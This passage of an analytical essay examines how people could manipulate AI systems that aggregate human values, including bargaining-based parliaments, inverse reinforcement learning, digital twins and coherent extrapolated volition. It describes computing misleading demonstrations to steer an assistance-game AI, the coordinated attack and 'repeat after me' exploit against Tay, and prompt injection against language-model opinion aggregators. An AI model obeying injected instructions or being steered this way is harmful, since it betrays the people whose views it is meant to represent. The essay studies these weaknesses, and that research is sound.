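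Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with 51 per cent of the delegates would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer this version because it encourages compromise without a lottery's risk of selecting something almost nobody wants.

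In the charter election, the pretended lottery removes the reason to abandon a losing favourite. A delegate for C who switched to B would believe she was trading a 1 per cent chance of her first choice for a 1 per cent chance of her second. But she could still make a deal with other delegates. Suppose the supporters of A and of C each value their favourite charter at 10, B at 7 and the remaining charter at 0. If 20 delegates for A and all 20 for C agree to vote for B, each side believes it is giving up a 20 per cent chance of its favourite, worth 2, for an extra 40 per cent chance of B, worth 2.8. B then wins by 75 votes to 25.

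If B were worth only 4 to them, this deal would leave both sides worse off, so the delegates would vote for their favourites and A would win with 45 votes. But the people they represent may know how the AI really counts the votes. The twenty supporters of C could tell the AI that B is their favourite, and their delegates would sincerely vote for B and elect it by 55 to 45. Newberry and Ord suggest preventing strategic voting by stipulating that the delegates don't know how the votes are counted. This works for imaginary delegates of moral theories, which have no outside interests, but not for real people, because Gibbard's theorem on game forms covers the whole procedure from their reports to the final result.

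A real lottery would remove this reason to desert C, but people could still exaggerate their dislike of a compromise to get more in return for accepting it.

### Which decisions to settle together

Delegates can trade only across decisions that they consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally probable moral theories and two decisions. Each theory assigns high stakes to a different decision and low stakes to the other. Applying the Nash rule to the decisions separately results in a coin toss for each. Applying it to both together selects each theory's preferred option on its high-stakes decision, and both theories score 9 on a scale from −10 to 10.

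Combining decisions therefore seems better, but Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that settled everything at once would face a hopelessly complex problem. If it instead considers choices one at a time, it may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whoever sets the agenda could exploit this by choosing the order of the votes.

Delegates might also vote to exclude other delegates. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion, considered a parliament that must choose the values of a more powerful successor AI. A majority could choose a successor that represents only the majority. One participant reported that two workshops had failed to find a voting system that reliably prevents this. The pretended lottery gives delegates some reason to agree in advance not to exclude each other, but a delegate who fears being excluded may prefer to exclude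 others first.

### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the pretended lottery can give enormous power to people who sincerely want to hurt others. His example is a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates vote for that punishment. The other delegates think these votes create a real chance of it, so they offer concessions to get the fanatics' delegates to vote for something milder.

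Suppose the fanatics are 1 per cent of the population. For everyone else, a good future is worth 1, the maximum punishment −10,000 and a lesser punishment −50. The fanatics value the maximum punishment at 1, the lesser one at 0.5 and a good future for heretics at 0. Without a deal, the others expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −99, and the fanatics expect 0.01. Both groups would rather have the lesser punishment for certain, so every delegate may vote for it, and it wins unanimously. The majority would then have accepted the lesser punishment to avoid a risk that did not exist, because the fanatics would have lost the real count by 99 votes to 1.

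Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates, though he had no full definition of it. Such a ban would not help here, because the fanatics sincerely vote for what they most want, as delegates are meant to.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. In his figures, 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a random person became dictator, everyone else could expect

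0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

If negotiations started from random dictatorship, the majority's default prospects would be slightly worse than nothing, so it would accept a deal that gave a hostile 1 per cent all the world's resources in exchange for a promise to harm nobody. Yudkowsky concluded that random dictatorship should not be the starting point.

His figures give the most the hostile group could demand, and the bargaining rule determines how much of that it gets. Suppose its members would be as happy controlling all resources harmlessly as creating hell, and both sides value resources in proportion to their share. The table shows the Nash solution when random dictatorship is the disagreement point. One column uses the product of every person's gains, and the last treats the population as two equally powerful sides, as some participants in the online discussion suggested for two moral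 theories.

| Harm of hell, as a multiple of the benefit of heaven | Value of the lottery to the majority | Hostile group's share, counting each person | Hostile group's share, as one of two equal sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the group is selfish but harmless) | 0.99 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 2% | 51% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 11% | 100% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's figures and a gain counted for each person, hostility only doubles the group's share. But the share rises with the harm the group would like to do, and a superintelligence could probably do far more than 100 times as much harm as good. The table also assumes that harmless resources can satisfy the group. If its members want only to hurt people, any deal they accept must include some harm.

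### A reward for hostile values

Comparing the first row with the others shows that when two groups of the same size want the same land and wealth, the one that would also enjoy tormenting its neighbours gets more of both. A group could exploit this by pretending to be hostile, if the AI relied on what people said. If the AI could read people's real values, the group would have to become hostile, or raise its children to be.

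Acquiring such a hatred might do little harm by the group's original standards. As long as harmless resources still satisfy its members, the bargain gives them enough of those resources that they never act on the hatred. Their neighbours could respond by learning to hate them back. If two equal groups came to hate each other equally, each would get the same half as before, but both would suffer far more if the bargaining ever broke down.

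The rule cannot easily separate this kind of influence from the kind that Arbital favored giving to animal-rights activists. Both groups are small and care intensely about what happens to others. One wants to prevent suffering and the other wants to cause it, but a rule that counts only the strength of preferences treats them alike.

### Choosing a different fallback

A designer could drop the pretended lottery and let the delegates vote knowing that the majority wins. The fanatics would then have no leverage, but Cederborg objects that any majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) extends the point to every rule that must choose an option that beats all others head to head. Under such a rule, if 51 per cent of people want to hurt the other 49 per cent, they will get their way, even if they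 hardly care. A sufficiently powerful AI might not face the courts, rivals and risk of revolt that elected governments do.

Using the worst available result for each person as the disagreement point makes matters worse. With Yudkowsky's figures, if each person's gain is counted, the hostile group's share would rise from 2 to 100 per cent, because the majority's disagreement point would be certain hell instead of a 1 per cent chance of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider leaving out options that are worse for someone and better for nobody. This would exclude pointless horrors, but not hell, as long as somebody prefers it to everything else.

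A rule could also divide resources instead of drawing a dictator. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the moral theories that recommend them. If the world's resources were similarly divided in proportion to population, the hostile 1 per cent would control 1 per cent of them. But if each unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, the majority again expects 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. The division helps only if the rules also forbid people from using their shares against others.

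If the fallback is that the AI does nothing, hell drops out of the calculation and the hostile group's share in the example falls to 1 per cent. But people content with the world as it is would lose little if talks failed, so they could demand more than desperate people could. A state could also improve its position by seizing territory or hostages before the AI began. The Nash solution requires that nobody do worse than under the fallback, which gives everyone a veto. A fanatic who would rather have no AI than one that makes heretics happy could block every plan that helps heretics.

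### Ignoring hostile wishes

Cederborg's own proposal keeps the lottery but restricts which preferences count. The AI would ignore any preference about a particular person unless it expressed concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. The fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for punishment, so the other delegates would not need to make concessions to prevent it. Cederborg argues that almost any common-sense reading of the rule would solve the problem in his example.

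Harder cases depend on what counts as concern and whom a preference is about. A fanatic may sincerely believe that suffering will save a heretic's soul. He may also want a holy city to contain only believers, which sounds like a preference about a city but would mean expelling people. The rule could also exclude reasonable wishes. Someone may want the AI to stop a violent father because they care about his children, but that wish is also about the father, who would not approve. People would have a reason to present hostile wishes as kindness or general principles, and somebody would have to decide which descriptions to accept.

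### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Other proposals change how the rule treats the power to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* explains why several standard rules reward this power. These rules in effect base each side's share on an imaginary contest in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so a side can do well by hurting its opponent.

Suppose a factory beside a village can run cleanly, run dirtily or poison the river, and either side can pay the other.

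| Factory's choice | Value to the factory | Value to the village |
|---|---|---|
| Run cleanly | 2 | 8 |
| Run dirtily | 4 | 0 |
| Poison the river | 3 | −20 |

The total is highest, at 10, when the factory runs cleanly. In the imaginary contest, the factory would poison the river and finish 23 ahead of the village. The standard rule preserves this lead when dividing the total of 10, so the factory ends up with 16.5 and the village with −6.5. This division requires the village to pay the factory 14.5 for a clean river.

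A threat-resistant rule called the ROSE value starts from what the factory would do if it cared only about its own payoff, which is to run dirtily and make 4. The village pays it 2 to run cleanly, which leaves the factory with 4 and the village with 6. The option of poisoning the river doesn't affect the payment, however deadly the poison, because the factory would not choose that option for its own sake.

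This protects the village from a factory that makes threats only to extract money. But suppose the owner hates the villagers, so that poisoning the river is worth 9 to him. The rule now treats the poisoning as something he would do anyway, and the village must pay him 7 to prevent it. The payment depends on how much he would enjoy the harm rather than on how much the villagers would suffer, which limits what he can extract. He still earns more than an owner who feels no hatred, though such an owner could get the same payment by making a bet that pays him 6 if somebody poisons the river.

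## Inferring values from what people do

Votes, training labels and bargaining all depend on what people say about their own values, and people can lie. An AI could instead infer their values from what they do. Behavior seems harder to fake than words, because someone pretending to love opera would have to sit through performances they don't enjoy. But people who know that a machine is learning from their behavior may change it.

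Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this on 750 people with a custom music player. They told some participants that the player learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long people listened. The first group used the buttons about 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half of the participants said they already tried to steer recommendations in daily life, and some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of the same. These people only wanted better recommendations for themselves. When one system serves many people who disagree, they also have a reason to mislead it at one another's expense.

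### One machine with several people to help

In an assistance game, a machine tries to give a person what she wants but doesn't know at first what that is. Both do better if the machine learns her preferences, so she has good reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that assists several people at once.

In their model, each person has a private reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. The people act first, and each gives one demonstration, a fixed-length sequence of actions. The machine observes the demonstrations, infers what people want and acts to maximise everyone's total reward. Each person cares only about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

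Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies however the machine infers people's values, because the number of possible demonstrations is finite. Unless the machine uses one of the few schemes that the theorem allows, somebody's best demonstration will sometimes depend on what the others do. This problem arises only when people know that the machine is learning from them, because otherwise they have no reason to act differently.

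### Finding the best misleading demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from conduct to a reward function that would explain it. The version that Fickinger and his co-authors attacked assumes that rewards are linear in the features of conduct and, like the Bradley–Terry model, that people choose better options more often. The probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

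exp(*w* · φ(τ)),

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature over the demonstration and *w* is the list of weights. The machine pools everyone's demonstrations and picks the weights that make them most probable. With those weights, the machine's behaviour has the same features, on average, as the average demonstration. The method therefore rewards exaggeration, just as taking the mean of people's reports does.

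Suppose Dana and Eli each spend ten hours looking after a park while the machine watches. Dana wants the machine to plant trees for six hours a day, and Eli plants for two. If Dana also plants for six, the machine will plant for four. If she plants for ten, it will plant for six, which is what she wants. In general, someone who wants the machine's behaviour to have features φ* should aim for a demonstration with features

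*N* × φ* − the total of everyone else's features,

where *N* is the number of people.

That target may be impossible. If Dana wanted eight hours of planting, she would have to plant for fourteen hours in a ten-hour day. She can only get as close as possible, and the paper gives a polynomial-time method for doing so, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Checking every demonstration would take far too long, since four possible moves at each of 40 steps allow about 10²⁴ sequences. The method instead solves for how often to make each move in each place at each step. With 30 places, there are only 4,800 unknowns, and finding the values that come closest to the target is a standard least-squares problem. Computational difficulty therefore doesn't protect against this manipulation, though the strategist still has to know or guess what the others will do.

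The researchers tried the method in a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. In an earlier paper of the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) describe a five-by-six board with three features and 40 steps. One simulated person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. Her honest route was also her best one when the other person cared only about the first feature, but when the other person cared only about the third, the program found a misleading route that served her better.

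### When faking costs too much

Dana pays for her exaggeration with four extra hours of planting. Fickinger and colleagues use this kind of cost to escape Gibbard's theorem. They suppose that each person maximises

β × (her reward from her own demonstration) + (her expected reward from what the machine does),

where β measures how much the demonstration matters to her compared with the machine's behaviour. If people get enough of their rewards through their own work, the paper calls the arrangement "collegial".

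Suppose a person demonstrates a single action, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*. If she chooses anything but her best action, she loses at least one unit of reward, which lowers her payoff by at least β. She can gain at most *M*, if her lie switches the machine from its worst action to its best. So if β > *M*, honesty is the best strategy under any rule. The paper states the same bound for demonstrations of any length, but a longer task needs a larger β. Over *T* steps, a small lie may still lower her payoff by only β, while the machine's behaviour can be worth up to *T* × *M*.

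If the values of actions need not be whole numbers, the bound for a single action becomes *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best action and her next best. If those two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, β must exceed 100. Someone who is almost indifferent between two actions loses almost nothing by faking a preference for the worse one.

In the gridworld, the strategic person had reason to be honest once β exceeded 100, and the machine's behaviour then produced much higher total welfare. The threshold is specific to that board and those rewards, so it doesn't show how large β must be in other settings.

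A smaller β also helps, as a calculation with three voters and three options shows. They vote by plurality, with ties broken at random, and each voter's values for the options add up to 1. Lying helps a voter only if one of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes that option win.

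Suppose she values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If β is 0, lying gets her 0.4 instead of 0.33. If β is 1, it is as if she lived with her own choice for a day and then with the group's winner for a day. Honesty then gets her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying gets her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Lying can benefit her for a share 1/(3(1 + 2β)) of all possible sets of values, which falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1.

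Even when people act honestly, the machine has too little information, because their choices show only what each person likes best. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would choose it. The paper's remedy is to let people choose repeatedly and carry out a person's choice only if she has not made it before. An impatient person then chooses the options in order from best to worst.

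The machine finally picks an option by lottery. Half the time it gives every option the same chance, and otherwise it favours options that people chose early. In the worst case, the best possible total welfare is on the order of √(*m* log *m*) times what this method achieves, where *m* is the number of options.

### A machine that governs

The escape works if people's own actions matter much more to them than what the machine does afterwards. With a governing AI, the machine's actions would matter far more. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on the demonstration, β, falls the more often the machine acts, and that once it is small enough, only the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows are safe from manipulation. Suppose an AI watched people for a year and then governed for a thousand years, and each year mattered equally to them. β would be 0.001, and the manipulable share in the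 three-voter election would be 33.3 per cent, practically the same as if people lost nothing by lying.

This may overstate the danger from individuals, because the bound on β has to cover rules under which one person's conduct decides everything. If an AI averaged everyone's conduct, one person's year of pretending would matter as little as one vote among billions, so few people would bother pretending. A government, however, could order millions of citizens to act out a preference and punish those who refused. The citizens would bear most of the burden, and the government would gain a lasting influence over the AI.

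The AI could rely on records of what people did before they expected their conduct to count, since nobody could have staged that conduct to influence the AI. But this works only once, because people would behave differently after learning how the AI had used the records. What people bought when they were poor or badly informed is also weak evidence of what they would want from a powerful AI. To correct for that, the AI would have to extrapolate beyond their conduct.

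### Exaggeration in practice

Fickinger and colleagues give the chatbot Tay as a real example of people manipulating a machine that learned from them. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in the first 24 hours. The pranksters knew that Tay was learning and, according to Fickinger and colleagues, used both the extreme racism and the large number of their messages to pull it towards what they wanted.

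The two tactics can be combined to shift a simple average. Suppose 95 users send one message each with an offensiveness of 1 out of 10, and five pranksters actually want a chatbot at 4. If the pranksters send one message each at 4, the average is 1.15. If they send one message each at 10 instead, it rises to 1.45, and if they send ten each at 10, it reaches 4.1. The median would still be 1, because the pranksters sent only 50 of the 145 messages.

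Fickinger and his co-authors argue that the attack would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. This is plausible, but Tay is an imperfect example of learned values because some of its worst output was repetition, which required no learning. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reported that Tay would repeat any words a user gave it after the command "repeat after me".

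### Learned models as voters

A machine can also learn a separate model of each person and let the models vote, which is called virtual democracy. The system can then be used to decide new questions without consulting those people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using the answers of 1.3 million people to the Moral Machine's trolley problems. It estimates how much weight each person gives to features such as the victims' number and age, averages everyone's weights into a single model, and uses that model to choose between accidents.

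*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves that the Borda count is robust when models make errors in predicting people's preferences. That result doesn't cover lying. Random errors tend to cancel out, but someone who misleads the model that predicts her preferences can choose errors that all push the outcome her way.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens when people misreport their weights to a system that averages them. Suppose three quarters of people care only about how many lives a car saves, and the rest care only about sparing those who obeyed the law. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.75, 0.25). If cases of every kind are equally common, the average favours the minority's choice in about 20 per cent of the cases on which the groups disagree, somewhat less than the minority's 25 per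 cent share of the population.

The majority can take even that away by pretending to dislike people who obey the law. If it reports weights of about (0.94, −0.33), the average becomes (0.71, 0) and the minority loses every disputed case. Feffer and his co-authors prove that a majority can always cancel out a minority's report this way. In any stable outcome, where neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. There may be no stable outcome if the groups want nearly opposite things and are close in size.

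The model makes the simplifying assumptions that everyone in a group has identical values and reports weights directly. A Moral Machine participant who wanted to misreport would have to answer each question as if she held the false weights. Taking a separate median for each weight is strategyproof, but in this model it lets the majority win every disputed case even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship is also strategyproof, and it gives the minority its proportional share.

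### Misleading one's own digital twin

Newer proposals replace lists of weights with digital twins, language models that each stand in for a particular person. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted people's other choices better than assuming that everyone always sides with their own political camp's candidate. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes similar stand-ins for shareholders, and *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) would have models vote on behalf of absent voters, based on their past votes.

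A person may gain by giving her twin a false picture of herself. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most she can gain equals

The most she can gain by misleading the twin is the value to her of the best act she could lead it to take, minus the value to her of what it does if she is honest.

This follows almost directly, since she can steer the twin only through her description. It implies that an honest description is best exactly when it leads the twin to do the most useful thing she could get it to do.

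In the charter election, suppose A and B are tied and a supporter of C values C at 10, B at 7 and A at 0. If her twin votes for C, a coin toss decides between A and B, which gives her an expected value of 3.5. If she trains the twin to believe that she prefers B, its vote elects B, which she values at 7. Because the twin votes sincerely for the candidate it believes she prefers, she gains 3.5 by misleading it.

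A tactical twin would vote for B even if she were honest with it. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) compares AI delegates to hired lawyers with superhuman abilities, and a good lawyer would presumably do the same. But the twin would then cast the false ballot that she would have cast herself, probably more skilfully, so the votes would remain as poor a guide to people's values as before.

Misleading a twin can also be harmless if it only corrects the twin's mistakes. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website with 159 AI agents that learn their users' views in interviews, then write opinions and rank proposed statements while the users are away. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. A user whose agent keeps giving stock opinions might have to exaggerate her views to get it to express them.

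The temptation to mislead a twin also depends on how many decisions one description governs. If a twin votes on a thousand questions, a lie that helps on one may do harm on others, which again gives people some reason to be honest. Habermolt's users can avoid that harm by editing their agent's ranking on a single question. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. On the platform, a strategic revision would look the same as a correction of the agent's mistake or a change of mind.

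People can also influence a twin by choosing how much to tell it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models two people whose representatives' positions are averaged. A representative given little information about its user defaults to typical views. Telling it more takes effort, so people who agree leave the work to each other, while people who disagree reveal more to keep the average from moving away from their views. In the model, people can withhold information but cannot lie.

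Using a language model to combine people's opinions also allows a kind of attack that isn't possible with paper ballots. Gudiño-Rosero simulated prompt injection, in which someone submits an opinion worded to change how the model behaves, for example by making it amplify one view or leave out another. The attacker doesn't need to misstate any preference, because the text acts on the model as an instruction.

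## Coherent extrapolated volition and strategic voting

A person can mislead a digital twin because its only information about her is what she tells it and what she does. Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to go beyond this evidence. In his 2004 proposal, the AI would start from a readout of each person's brain, or from an approximate model of her mind, and work out what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. Strategic voting seems impossible under this proposal because nobody would fill in a ballot.

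### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition, which is what they want in a deeper sense. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, his decision is for box A but his volition is for box B.

Harder questions take Fred further from his present self. If he were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, he would need years of study before he could say how a superintelligence should work. Yudkowsky calls the gap between the present Fred and the extrapolated one "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once somebody explained it, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. An extrapolation can also have "spread", when the AI cannot predict which of several things Fred would want, and "muddle", when his wishes contradict each other, for example if he wants a banana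 only while he doesn't have one.

The AI would model each person as she would be if she knew more, had more time and ability to think, and were closer to the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Examining his mind would show that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

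The modelled people would also influence one another, as if they "had grown up farther together", because nobody forms her values in isolation. Each person would have some control over her own extrapolation, because the AI would check whether she would want a desire of hers included before using it.

### Adding up the wishes

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, it would stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

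In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement grows as more people share a wish, as they feel it more strongly, and as the philosophy behind it becomes more settled. It shrinks as more people actively oppose the wish. A slight and muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore fail against a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if one multiplied numbers by strength, the two groups would balance when each member of the smaller one cared six times as much.

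Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a particular future, and the wishes of people's distant future selves would serve mainly as warnings. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that those future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today.

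Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided to keep them in the paper only as a guess about what humanity might later choose. He had come to think that a starting rule that always required compromise would be too hard to replace with a better one, and that achieving a sufficiently strong win might require rewriting the AI's procedure entirely. CEV therefore has no fixed aggregation rule, so any claim that it prevents strategic voting has to hold for a wide range of rules.

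### Why a lie would gain nothing

Suppose the AI applied CEV to the hundred charter voters. A supporter of C who publicly claimed to prefer B would change only what she says, which the AI does not count. If she voted for B in an ordinary election, her vote would resemble Fred's request for box A, because it would be a decision about means, made for reasons the AI can read. The AI would find that she wants C most, B next and A least.

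Exaggeration fails for the same reason. Under range voting, someone who cares six times as much as her neighbours can claim to care ten times as much. An AI that measured the strength of her wish directly would still find that she cares six times as much. Even self-deception may not help, since Fred believed his own excuse for killing Steve and the AI still recognised it as an excuse.

Yudkowsky also expects people to have less to fight over after reflection, because some disagreements come from factual mistakes or impulses that people would rather not have. When two groups hate each other, their wishes cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. People have less to gain from manipulating the rule when they agree more.

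This argument works against misreporting in the strict sense if the AI reads minds accurately, but nobody can yet test whether it would. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, contrasts CEV's output with claims that people can check against outside facts today. A mistaken or tampered reading might look just like a surprising discovery about what humanity wants.

### Acts that change the reading

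Baum treats extrapolation as one more way of measuring people's values, and a person can change a measurement by changing what it measures. Let *a* be a list of everything people do before the AI reads their minds, *m*ᵢ(*a*) the mind that it then finds in person *i*, and *F* whatever the AI does with those minds. The result is

*g*(*a*) = *F*(*m*₁(*a*), *m*₂(*a*), …, *m*ₙ(*a*)).

This makes *g* a game form, so Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to it however wise the procedure *F* is. Unless *g* has a dictator or fewer than three possible results, the best action for some person before the reading may depend on what everyone else does. That action might be studying ethics, joining a monastery or paying a preacher to influence her neighbours' values. If the AI's choice involves chance, Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies instead.

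The theorem applies only if people's actions could bring about at least three outcomes. Yudkowsky thought CEV might provide only emergency help that nearly everyone agrees on. He imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would support some measure. If a simple majority were enough, more than a quarter of humanity would have to switch sides to change the result. Three outcomes might still be possible in principle, so the theorem could apply, but there might never be a situation in which somebody gains by acting strategically. The danger is greater where opinion is closely divided or a small, determined group can block a measure.

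The theorem also assumes that people may have any preferences over the results, meaning the present preferences by which they decide what to do now. If everyone already wanted whatever humanity would want on reflection, nobody would have a reason to interfere. But a person who trusts her own reflection may still want her extrapolated wishes to defeat other people's, and some people would not trust even their own reflection. Yudkowsky imagines religious extremists building such an AI, and he would not want them to find out beforehand that everyone would end up an atheist, in case it tempted them to meddle.

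Finally, people's acts must change what the AI concludes. Whether they do depends on how much a person's starting point still influences her values after reflection. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, AI researcher Goertzel (2005) considered the possibility that highly intelligent minds all reach one of a few stable sets of values, and that a person's surroundings determine which. He asked whether the AI should then adopt the set that most people would reach, averaged over all plausible surroundings.

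That rule would again be plurality voting, but it would count the values people would reach instead of the ballots they cast. Suppose reflection left the charter voters' first choices unchanged. The supporters of C would then benefit if eleven of them were going to end up favoring B instead. Averaging over many imagined surroundings would weaken the effect of anyone's actual surroundings, but changes to the mind from which the extrapolation starts would still affect the result. Goertzel also considered giving each set of values a share of the universe in proportion to how many people would reach it, which resembles random dictatorship with the probabilities used as shares. He objected that it might turn out that none of the resulting groups wanted such a division.

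How much this matters depends on what people can foresee. Hardly anyone could predict what a superintelligence would infer from a slightly different mind. Yudkowsky said he wanted his own choices to play some part in the extrapolation, but not in a way he understood well enough to "manipulate my extrapolated vote". A government or church can act on a less precise prediction. If it expects people raised in its doctrine to be more likely to keep it on reflection, it has a reason to raise more people that way. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists rhetoric, along with money and hacking, as a way to manipulate a poorly protected alignment target. CEV discounts persuasion that rests on factual errors, but persuasion that changes what people care about may still affect the result.

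### Reading people before they know

This AI could use a snapshot of everyone's mind taken before anybody knew about the plan, just as an AI that learns from conduct could rely on old records. Nothing people did afterwards could change the snapshot, so *g* would have only one possible result and the theorem would not apply.

Nobody recorded the world's brains before Yudkowsky published CEV in 2004. An AI could try to reconstruct their earlier states from present brains and old records, but people may have altered both. A snapshot taken today would probably be almost as good as one from before 2004, because very few people have arranged their lives to influence a future extrapolation. Later snapshots would be less useful as more people took the prospect seriously. Announcing a future snapshot date would give every faction a deadline for influencing the result. Keeping the date secret would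 work only as long as nobody leaked or guessed it.

A snapshot would also conflict with another part of CEV. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait. To learn what people decide, it would have to look at them again, and by then they might have acted strategically. An AI that did not look again would miss sincere changes of mind as well as strategic ones, and it would ignore everyone born after the snapshot.

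Goertzel proposed, partly for amusement, repeating the extrapolation instead of relying on a single snapshot of humanity. An extrapolator would publish its estimate of humanity's volition, people would study it together, and a second extrapolator would then start from the people who had studied it. Once several rounds in a row gave nearly the same answer, people could begin to trust it. He liked the idea because it would keep living people involved in the decision and let later rounds correct the approximations of earlier ones.

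Each published result would also work like an opinion poll. If the first round reported that A would win, supporters of C would learn that they could get B instead by changing what the next extrapolator found in them. If enough of them managed this and the next three rounds all reported B, the agreement could mean either that people had learned something or that they had settled into a successful strategy.

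### Strategy inside the extrapolation

A snapshot prevents people from preparing for the reading, but the people in the AI's model go on learning afterwards and would eventually learn how the AI was going to combine their wishes. CEV also includes their influence on each other, so they could talk, form blocs and make deals.

If the AI only observes how much each modelled person likes each result, those people do not vote, so they cannot vote strategically. Yudkowsky gives them a more active role. In a June 2004 mailing-list post, he explained that the collective volition makes the decisions, including decisions about the AI's own code, rather than being something outside the AI that the AI tries to satisfy. His 2004 paper likewise describes extrapolated people voting. In one of its scenarios, 80 per cent of them vote to rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20 per cent.

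If extrapolated people make decisions, those decisions are acts in a game form. Extrapolated people would also be unusually capable strategists, because they would know far more about each other's wishes and could work out which vote would help them most. Real elections have some protection against strategic voting because voters lack this knowledge.

Extrapolated people might be too honest to use their knowledge to vote strategically. CEV makes people more like those they wish they were, and many people wish to be more truthful. But tactical voting need not seem dishonest to a thoughtful person. A supporter of C who votes for B to keep A from winning can explain her vote openly and defend it on reflection. If she believes that A would be a moral disaster, becoming a better person may strengthen her resolve to stop it.

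She might not even need to vote tactically. The AI asks which of her desires she wants it to include, so she could ask it to leave out her wish for C, and it would then count her as a supporter of B. The result would be the same as if she had cast a false ballot, even though she would not have lied and the AI would have followed its instructions.

Fixed limits on the AI would reduce the damage that strategic majorities could do. *Position* objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because only humanity's extrapolated wishes determine what is right. The paper proposes requirements such as honesty and lawfulness that even those wishes could not override. Such limits would rule out some of the worst results, but many more than two possible results would remain, and people would still have reasons to compete over them.

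### Deleting strategic thoughts

Arbital's page on CEV deals with one kind of strategic thinking inside the extrapolation. It starts from the worry that 90 per cent of humanity might turn out, even after reflection, to be selfish enough to want a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. In 2004, Yudkowsky had suggested that a single person, the Last Judge, might look at the result and answer only yes or no. Arbital replaces the judge with the extrapolated wishes of everyone who contributed to building the AI, in a procedure with three stages:

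1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition. The contributors' extrapolated volition then accepts or rejects the result as a whole, without being able to amend it.
2. If the contributors reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback too.
3. If they also reject the fallback, the AI shuts down safely.

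The contributors' vote comes after the extrapolation but could still affect its result, for a reason similar to the one behind Newcomb's problem. As *the strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* recounts the problem, a computer puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will not take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box get the million, and people who take both get a thousand. Just as the computer's action depends on how it predicts people will reason, extrapolated people who foresee how the contributors will vote could choose a result that will barely pass. Arbital calls this a "UDT influence", after updateless decision theory, which recommends choosing the policy that works best when others can predict it.

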